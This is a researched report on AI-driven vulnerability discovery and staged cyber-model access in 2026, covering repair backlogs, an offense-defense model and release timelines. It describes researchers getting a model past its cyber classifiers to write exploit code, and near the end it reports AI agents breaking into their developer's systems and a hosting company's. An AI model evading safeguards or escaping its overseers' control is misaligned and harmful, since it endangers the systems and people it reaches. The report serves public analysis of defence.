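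VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 repairs, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck is a security company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. Its researcher Patrick Garrity took the lower figure from Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Most entries in the ledger show only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic had already written the report. Anthropic identifies a vulnerability only when its disclosure period ends, so the ledger probably leaves out many recent repairs. Garrity found 442 public identifiers for vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic when he searched other records as well. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the truth, even though it is self-reported.

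Garrity has better reason to doubt the share of findings that Anthropic calls true positives, which had risen to 94.2%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes vulnerabilities that someone had already reported and ones that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It measures how often the model has found a real flaw, not how often a report gives a maintainer something new and worth acting on.

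### Why repairs take so long

The backlog begins before any maintainer sees a report. One of the firms has to reproduce the vulnerability and judge its severity. Someone must then check whether a fix already exists and write a report that a maintainer new to the problem can act on. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were already known. Anthropic says that many others are real but remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

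Duplicates waste some of that capacity. The ledger listed two in September and about 1,650 in November. Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same vulnerability, and it withdraws an entry when the vulnerability was already known. It had sent many of the duplicates to maintainers before it discovered the overlap, and then had to lower its published total of reports. Garrity took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing vulnerabilities while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. That may well happen, but these entries don't record it.

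Maintainers have the least time available. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud computing projects, points out in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that many maintainers check reports, write patches and prepare new releases in their spare time. Serious vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

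Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, gives the best account of what it is like to receive these reports. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites him as saying that the rate of security reports to curl had doubled in a year. In late October a fellow maintainer signed curl up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports no human has checked. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a single email on 5 November listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. He spent several days passing them to his colleagues a few at a time.

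The team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs with no real effect on security, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed.

These results clarify the argument about true positives. The model correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the rate the outside firms report, but 11% were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard. Curl is a hard test because it has had years of scrutiny, and its serious vulnerabilities may be mostly gone. The firms also mainly check candidates that look serious, while the model rated nearly all of curl's as minor.

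Stenberg thought the reports were good but far too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Some came with a patch that was almost exactly right. More often someone had to work through the report and write the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks after the email. He also noticed that no user had ever run into these problems. A serious vulnerability is still dangerous in that case, because attackers look for flaws that users never see. But when the vulnerability is trivial, volunteers are spending their evenings on something that may never matter.

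With better patches, maintainers would have less of this work to do, but they would still have to look for mistakes that automated tests miss and maintain the code afterwards.

Users must then install the new version. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched when the project has released a fix, and says this does not mean people have installed it. One of the vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would look real. The library now has a patch, but a device that contains wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adds the new version to the device's software and the owner installs that update.

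Releasing a patch can increase the risk to people who install it late, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw it fixes. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Aspen Digital cites data that put the average time from disclosure to first exploitation at under a day. It also reports that organisations now take a median of 43 days to deal fully with the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those under attack, up from 32. These figures are not specific to Glasswing, and they cover the vulnerabilities that attackers favour, so they are a poor guide to a typical one.

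### Why Mozilla was faster

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This was more than ten times the number it had found with an earlier Claude model two releases before. It was also nearly three times the number that the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had together repaired by late May.

Firefox is open source too, so open code cannot explain the difference. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and can decide what is worth fixing. They don't have to persuade a stranger that a report is genuine, and they control the release schedule. Firefox also updates itself on most users' machines, which solves much of the problem of getting fixes installed.

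Businesses working on their own code show the same pattern. In May Anthropic began offering them Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is weaker than Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code, without relying on volunteers or a disclosure process. It did not publish how many vulnerabilities the scans had found or how serious they were, so there is no repair rate to compare with the 14%. Even so, the companies repaired far more vulnerabilities using the weaker model than volunteers did using reports from the stronger one.

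### Whether more discovery eventually favours defence

Theory offers a well-known reason to put up with a bad start. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding vulnerabilities, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

Suppose a program contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. The number that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is then, on average:

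A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 10 vulnerabilities and each side finds two, the attacker will know of 1.6, on average, that the defender doesn't. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and zero when each finds all ten. It rises at first because two sides that have searched little rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more to exploit. It falls later because the defender has found nearly all of them.

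Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated discovery, which works like an increase in effort on both sides. They assumed that the two sides find vulnerabilities independently, that nobody adds new ones in the meantime, and that the number found grows in proportion to effort. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, because two sides using similar tools will tend to find the same vulnerabilities, and any vulnerability that both have found counts as closed in the model.

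Glasswing shows how much depends on that last step, because a defender who has found a vulnerability has not necessarily closed it. The formula is easy to adjust. Let r be the share of the defender's finds that defenders repair before an attacker uses them:

A × (N − rD) / N

If r is 1, this is the original model, and the advantage starts to shift towards defence once each side has found half the vulnerabilities. If r is 0.6, the shift starts only when each side has found 83% of them. If r is below 0.5, the shift never starts, and the attacker has more to exploit each time both sides increase their effort. In November, 12% of reported open-source vulnerabilities had a known patch. With r at 0.12, if an attacker and a defender each find all ten vulnerabilities, the attacker still has 8.8 that work.

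That value of r is too low in some respects, because some reports were mistaken, many were recent, and an attacker may not get to a vulnerability before the maintainer does. It is too high in another, because a released patch protects only the users who install it. A single value for all software is also misleading. For the vulnerabilities that Mozilla found in Firefox, r must be close to 1, so the original argument works well there, but r may be well under a half for a small library maintained by one overworked volunteer.

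When attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, defenders gain an advantage only if they repair vulnerabilities quickly. Aspen Digital describes researchers who reproduced findings like those of Mythos Preview with cheaper, widely available models. Stenberg likewise assumed that if Anthropic had not reported curl's bugs, someone else with a good model would have. Quick patching means that attackers using these models find vulnerabilities that have already been fixed, rather than ones still waiting in the maintainers' queue.

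The argument also depends on defenders finding vulnerabilities faster than programmers write new ones. A strong model searched curl and found almost nothing that mattered, which hints that this is possible. Many of Glasswing's members also check new code with the model before they release it, which stops some vulnerabilities from reaching users. The growing total of candidates doesn't show whether defenders are getting ahead, because Anthropic's reports covered 281 projects in May and 680 in November, and searching new projects would raise the total even if the old ones were nearly clean.

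So far there is little sign that attackers are using what Glasswing found. Of the 442 vulnerabilities Garrity tracked, attackers had exploited two. He concludes that Anthropic oversold the danger. He may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the serious vulnerabilities first, or if few attackers yet had a comparable model. Slow repair does much less harm while attackers are still searching by hand, so the danger depends heavily on how long defenders keep their lead.

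*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. A company that spends nothing gets no benefit from the later, better part of the curve. The model also covers only undiscovered vulnerabilities, and a thief with an employee's password doesn't need one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

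### Whether competition pushed repair aside

Competition may partly explain why Glasswing's money went to finding vulnerabilities when repairing them needed it more. Anthropic expected other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which was a reason to search as much software as possible at once. A large number of discoveries also brings Anthropic good publicity within weeks, whereas repairs happen months later in other people's projects. Garrity wondered early on whether the programme was a marketing campaign. The credits have a commercial use too, since members who come to rely on the model can keep using it at full price.

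But Anthropic also kept its best model off general sale, which a company concerned only with keeping up would not have done. Within seven weeks of the launch it said publicly that repair had become the bottleneck, and in June it said it would shift its support towards disclosing vulnerabilities, fixing them and installing the fixes. SecurityWeek reports that the company later set up a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), a technology news site, the grants pay for patching vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways others can copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

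Other companies have put money into repair too. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Red Hat, the IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software to businesses, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October through a project called Lightwell. OpenAI paid for similar work with Trail of Bits. If AI companies are competing over security, they now compete partly over who can get vulnerabilities fixed.

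The simpler explanation is that discovery is easier to automate than repair. A model can search a thousand projects without anyone's permission, and a crash shows that it has found a bug. A repair requires judgement about what the program should do, and the consent of its maintainers. AIxCC is useful evidence because its scoring rewarded repair more than discovery and no team had a product to sell during the contest. Its systems still patched fewer of the planted vulnerabilities than they found, but the gap was much smaller than in Glasswing, where most reports had no patch. Much of the difference between the two gaps must come from a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept repairs, as the contrast with Mozilla suggests.

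Competition may have more to do with that shortage, although the competitors are the companies that use open-source software, and the problem is older than AI. A bank that pays to maintain a shared library also makes its rivals' systems safer, so each bank has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Joint funds such as Alpha-Omega exist to get round this. They received only a tiny share of Anthropic's original commitment, and the $35 million fund pays in Claude credits, which are most useful to projects that already have someone to act on the results.

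OSS Scanner saves Anthropic the work of checking findings by leaving it to the maintainers. Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious vulnerabilities, and acknowledges that many cannot. Curl, which is about as well prepared as a volunteer project can be, joined willingly. After one batch of findings, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if they continued to be this trivial.

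## Early access for defenders when AI companies compete

Through staged access, members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview nine weeks before Anthropic put a comparable model on general sale. Release dates are a sensible place to look for evidence of whether competition between AI companies is pushing defence aside.

### Who gets in, and what they may do

OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. The next step was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security tasks, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Nine days after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI said in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The Daybreak programme followed in May,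 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red.

Filters around the model block many requests about hacking from ordinary customers, and the model itself learned in training to refuse some. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the filters but leaves the model unchanged. Red members get a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

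OpenAI tested the tiers on requests such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on, answered 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. Its predecessor answered 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about the refusals. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a program that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Such a program could be useful to a company testing its own defences or to a thief.

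Blue is therefore of very little use to someone who needs to prove that a vulnerability is exploitable. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for other work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to intrusions and checking patches.

The Red model is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at only some tasks. It was better at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were too short. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test at the standard limit of 300 turns. Red access therefore mainly gives members wider permissions, along with a model that is somewhat better at building exploits.

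OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6-Cyber shows why a defender might want that permission. The model examined V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and found that V8's compiler sometimes skipped a safety check when converting a value to a whole number. An undefined value could then become a very large number. If a program used that number as a position in a list, the compiler might wrongly assume it was within the list and leave out the boundary check, letting an attacker read or overwrite other data. The damage would normally stay inside a protected area of memory, but the model found a second vulnerability that led out of it. Google fixed the first and rated it high severity. OpenAI also reports finding more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system and is still working to disclose and repair them.

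OpenAI's help pages for November describe how it vets applicants. An individual must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who wants to write exploits needs an exception from OpenAI. Organisations describe their security work and what they want the model for, and Red requires separate approval. A contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access to either tier. Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of its partner programme, which is for security vendors that want to build the models into products.

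Blue members had also fallen behind by November. Their lighter restrictions covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not OpenAI's more capable Astra or any of the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. On those models, Blue members faced the same safeguards as the general public. OpenAI said it was working on extending the Astra arrangement to Blue members. Even Red members needed additional approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

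Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Claude Mythos, which is for vetted organisations, doesn't have the cyber safeguards. When Anthropic launched the pair in June, it said that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered a classifier. The rate is probably higher for security staff, because the cyber classifiers screen for the kind of work they ordinarily do.

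### Releases from April to November 2026

| Date | For vetted defenders | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: Mythos Preview | |
| April | OpenAI: GPT-5.4-Cyber | |
| 19 May | | Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Early June | Anthropic: Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations | |
| 9 June | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Anthropic: Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5 after a US government order | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 |
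| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations | |
| By 30 June | | Moonshot AI (China): Kimi K2.7 |
| 1 July | | Fable 5 returns |
| Early August | | OpenAI delays Astra |
| 10 August | OpenAI: GPT-5.6-Cyber | |
| 21 August | Anthropic: Mythos 5 for business customers' code scans | |
| 1 September | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 |
| By 29 October | | Z.ai (China): GLM 5.3 |
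| 9 November | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 |
| By 21 November | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI: Astra; Google: Gemini 4 Carbon |

Most of the exact dates come from the developers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covers the September release, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) covers the delay to Astra. A date marked "by" is the latest date the model could have appeared.

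In June, Anthropic stopped giving vetted defenders its models before the public got equivalents. The public waited nine weeks for an equivalent of Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 each came out on the same day as their public counterparts. OpenAI likewise built GPT-5.6-Cyber on a model that was already on sale. Since June, much of the vetted defenders' advantage has come from having capabilities that safeguards block for everyone else. That advantage disappears if attackers bypass the safeguards or can download an equally good model without any.

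### The June suspension

Anthropic expected people to attack the safeguards, so it made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. A trick that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material. The danger is a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one before the launch without success, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test.

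Amazon researchers then found a smaller gap. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the exploit. The US government responded on 12 June, three days after the launch, by placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

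Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers had exposed nothing special, because every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to those models could check it. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

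Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a weakness in the public version. To fix it, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. No competitor caused the loss of access, which took more time from defenders than any rival's release that month.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

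Attackers can avoid safeguards by running an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. The defenders' lead therefore lasts, at most, roughly as long as the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

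AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the lag at six to seven months on 16 October. For general AI ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of only four months since January, so open-weight developers seem slower to match closed models at hacking.

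If Epoch's figure holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early October and early November. Glasswing's first members would have had a lead of six or seven months, and those who joined in early June would have had four or five. A business that began scanning its code with Mythos 5 on 21 August would have had seven to eleven weeks. If AISI's lower figure of four months holds instead, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview in early August, before that business started.

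These are averages, and Mythos Preview may have been a bigger step than usual, which would make its lead longer. One check is Epoch's report on 29 October that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos Preview had done similar work on Firefox for about $2,000 per exploit. The two tests differed and cover one kind of task, but they suggest that a cheap open-weight model reproduced, in less than seven months, one of the most worrying abilities of a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell.

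Seven months was plenty of time for Mozilla but far too little for most volunteer projects. Each stronger restricted model gives defenders a new head start, but attackers can still exploit any unfixed flaws that an older model could find.

### Whether small models could already do it

The security company AISLE argued within two days of Glasswing's launch that defenders didn't need Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on a vulnerability that Anthropic had showcased. It was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service. Fort gave the models the code, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of text).

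Fort showed the models only the faulty function, so they did not have to search FreeBSD's kernel for it. The kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code, and choosing which few dozen to examine is a large part of finding a flaw. Fort also told the models that the function handled data arriving over the network and that the sender controlled the length of one field. This was a strong hint, because the mistake was a failure to check that length.

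A reader then suggested showing the models the repaired function. Fort ran six models three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. If a model reports a vulnerability in both versions, its report is little evidence that it detected the original flaw. Fort published this result himself and took it as evidence that the checking system around a model matters more than the model.

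Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, was a much fairer test. Six models read the whole 1,653-line file, with several rounds of checking and prompts designed for this type of memory error. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17. Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel using one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. He and his coding assistants reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, and several turned out to be real bugs, including a 26-year-old memory error whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing. All the scans and tests cost less than $100 in total.

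In an outside attempt described in *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both models at first seemed to miss the vulnerability.

Fort sells a rival product that works with any company's models, so he has a commercial reason to play down the value of Anthropic's. Still, his second experiment makes it hard to believe that restricting Mythos kept simple memory errors hidden from attackers. The restriction probably did more to hide subtler flaws. Only one of the eight models fully explained the OpenBSD vulnerability that Anthropic had also showcased. Mythos had split the FreeBSD exploit, which was over 1,000 bytes long, across 15 requests to get it through an opening of about 300 bytes. None of the eight models worked out that method. Some of the small models suggested alternatives, but nobody tested them.

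### How rivalry can shorten the lead

A model that only a few hundred organisations can use earns much less than one on general sale. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in early June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later it launched Fable 5. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so the timing looks worse than it is. But the company also said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

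Defenders outside the vetted group were among those affected. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that Fable 5 would block some legitimate security work. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. With more time, Anthropic might have built narrower safeguards that blocked fewer defenders. This is the best evidence here that commercial haste hurt defence, though Anthropic says it hurried for broad public benefit and doesn't mention rivals.

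Rivals' releases have a more direct effect, because one company's restraint helps only while no one else offers the same ability without restrictions. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that his company had given its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since released open-weight models with such capabilities. The Decoder notes that these models are also cheaper to run.

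A public release can help those competitors catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer can distil any model it can query. In September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and CISA in accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Fable 5 also has classifiers meant to detect distillation. If Anthropic had limited the model to vetted partners, outsiders would have had far fewer answers to copy.

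Computing power is the third pressure. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from standard subscriptions after two weeks, until it had more capacity. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model, so defenders and ordinary customers presumably compete for the same machines. In this case, the planned limits applied to ordinary subscribers, while every existing user of Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

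Release dates are only indirect evidence that competition pushes defence aside. Stronger evidence would be a company moving staff or computing power from defence to product development. In the one transfer that Anthropic describes, it moved people from other teams to double the number working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Working on safeguards isn't the same as building tools for defenders, and Anthropic doesn't name the teams that lost people. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra after tests showed critical hacking ability is also inconsistent with the idea that companies drop precautions whenever a rival is close.

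### How rivalry has helped defenders

The same competition has given defenders more options. Eleven days after OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could scan their code with Mythos 5. Anthropic also said it would widen its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens restrictions for approved security teams. A security team frustrated with one company can now turn to the other, though neither company was simply copying its competitor, since OpenAI's scheme is older than Glasswing.

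Prices have fallen too. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In November, Anthropic cut these prices to $8 and $40 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This makes it noticeably cheaper for defenders to search a large codebase repeatedly.

The companies also compete on ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61%. The two companies used different tasks, so the gap may not reflect any difference in ability. But the comparison appears on a page for customers, which suggests that Anthropic wants security teams' business.

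These products reach organisations that can pass the vetting and pay for them. Competition gives AI companies little reason to help anyone else, except for publicity or as charity.

### Public warnings and promises

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned business leaders that AI would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a breach. They admitted that none of this advice was new. They also urged defenders to use AI. At the time, a US government order had left those defenders without Mythos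 5.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from attackers. He is probably right about the long run, but "moot" goes too far because a six-month delay is valuable to an organisation that can patch its systems in six weeks.

The AI companies made their own appeal on 27 August. More than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) also lists Visa, Mastercard and several large security firms among the signatories. The signatories want every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as an emergency, second only to critical business operations. They ask governments to pay for the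 defence of essential services that lack money or staff. They ask AI companies to provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially to poorly funded infrastructure operators.

These are recommendations more than promises, so a signatory that did nothing further would not be breaking its word. The letter specifies no sums of money and, as TechInformed points out, no deadlines.

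The two leading AI companies have delivered some of what the letter describes. OpenAI says it has approved 2,000 organisations for Daybreak. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. Anthropic said in August that it would later offer access to Mythos-class models through its verification programme, and by 9 November organisations could apply. It announced that plan and its $35 million fund for open-source security six days before the letter came out, so the letter can't have prompted either.

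The signatories suggested that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Approvals and credits don't measure any of these, since an approved organisation may have fixed many vulnerabilities or never used the model.

### If the strongest models stay inside the companies

Staged access assumes that developers will eventually let outsiders use their best models. On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at both companies no longer thought this would be safe. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could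 slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Keeping the models internal would withhold them from vetted defenders as well as the public. The defenders' lead is the difference between the best model they can use and the best one their attackers can use. At their recent pace, open-weight developers would take six or seven months to match the last model defenders had received. The lead would then be gone, however far ahead the private models were. Catching up might take longer, since distillation would be harder without new public models to copy.

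The companies could instead do some of the defending themselves, as Anthropic did when it searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. That works less well for a bank or a hospital, which would have to give an AI company its private code. Maintainers would also receive more reports from outsiders, and reviewing reports is already the bottleneck.

Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI learned this in July, when a group of its AI agents broke into its own research systems and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechInformed, an independent assessment found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that none of the models it was preparing for release was involved.

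## US federal spending on attack and on defence

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that included $1 billion for "offensive cyber operations", or breaking into other countries' systems to spy or cause damage. The Trump administration had recently asked Congress to cut CISA's 2026 budget by about $495 million. In April 2026, four days before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million for 2027. The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. earmarks $1B for 'offensive cyber operations'* called the law "all offense, no defense", and other critics have drawn the same contrast.

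The $1 billion and the CISA figures are not directly comparable. The $1 billion covers four years, an average of $250 million a year, while each CISA figure covers one year. The $1 billion is also law, while the CISA figures are requests, and Congress decides how much the agency gets.

### What CISA asked for and what it got

The table's official requested and enacted figures come from *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan analysis for Congress. DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. US fiscal years start in October and are named after the year in which they end.

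| Fiscal year | Administration's request for CISA | Enacted by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not given | $2.873 billion |
| 2026 | $2.378 billion | $2.605 billion |
| 2027 | $2.487 billion | stopgap at the 2026 level until 11 December 2026 |

For 2026 the administration wanted to cut CISA's budget by 17%. Congress cut it by 9%, or $268 million, which is close to the $250 million a year it added for attack. The contrast between spending on attack and on defence is therefore real, but about half as large as the requests suggest. Congress passed the two changes in separate laws almost ten months apart, and there is no sign that one paid for the other.

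Congress has not finished the 2027 budget. In June the House Appropriations Committee announced that it had approved, by 34 votes to 27, a bill that moves $100 million from earlier years to CISA's main functions (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). Republicans said the bill gave CISA $2.4 billion, and Democrats called this a cut of $250 million (CyberScoop, *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version on 12 November. Congress has kept the government running on a stopgap law, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Harvard University, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*, 2026). In early December CISA was therefore still on its 2026 budget, and the $707 million cut had not happened.

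### Where the $707 million comes from

Press accounts of the 2027 request differ on the size of the cut and the budget it starts from. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reports a drop of about $500 million, from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* mentions a second official figure for the cut, $361 million. The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026) projected that CISA would have just over $2 billion.

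AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, explains most of the difference in *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. The $707 million is the total taken from existing programmes, but after transfers and adjustments, CISA's budget would be about $386 million below its 2025 level. Some of the added money is for chemical, biological and nuclear threat work that the administration wants to move into CISA from elsewhere in the department.

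The other two figures probably both describe CISA's operations account, which pays for most of its staff and daily work. That account would fall by about $360 million, from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion, which is the "just over $2 billion". The administration also requested $2.38 billion for the whole agency in 2026, so the account and the agency total are easy to confuse.

The $386 million is therefore the right measure of the change in CISA's total budget, while the $707 million better reflects what would happen to its existing work. Neither figure covers only cyber defence, since the programmes facing cuts include school safety and bomb prevention. The request is $118 million (4.5%) lower than what Congress enacted for 2026. But the administration published it 27 days before the 2026 budget became law, so officials were not responding to the final figure.

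Aaron Colclough, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, told AFCEA that the request looked like the president's "usual high opening bid". The 2026 result supports his view. But an agency still has to plan around a low funding request, and staff who want job security may leave before Congress decides.

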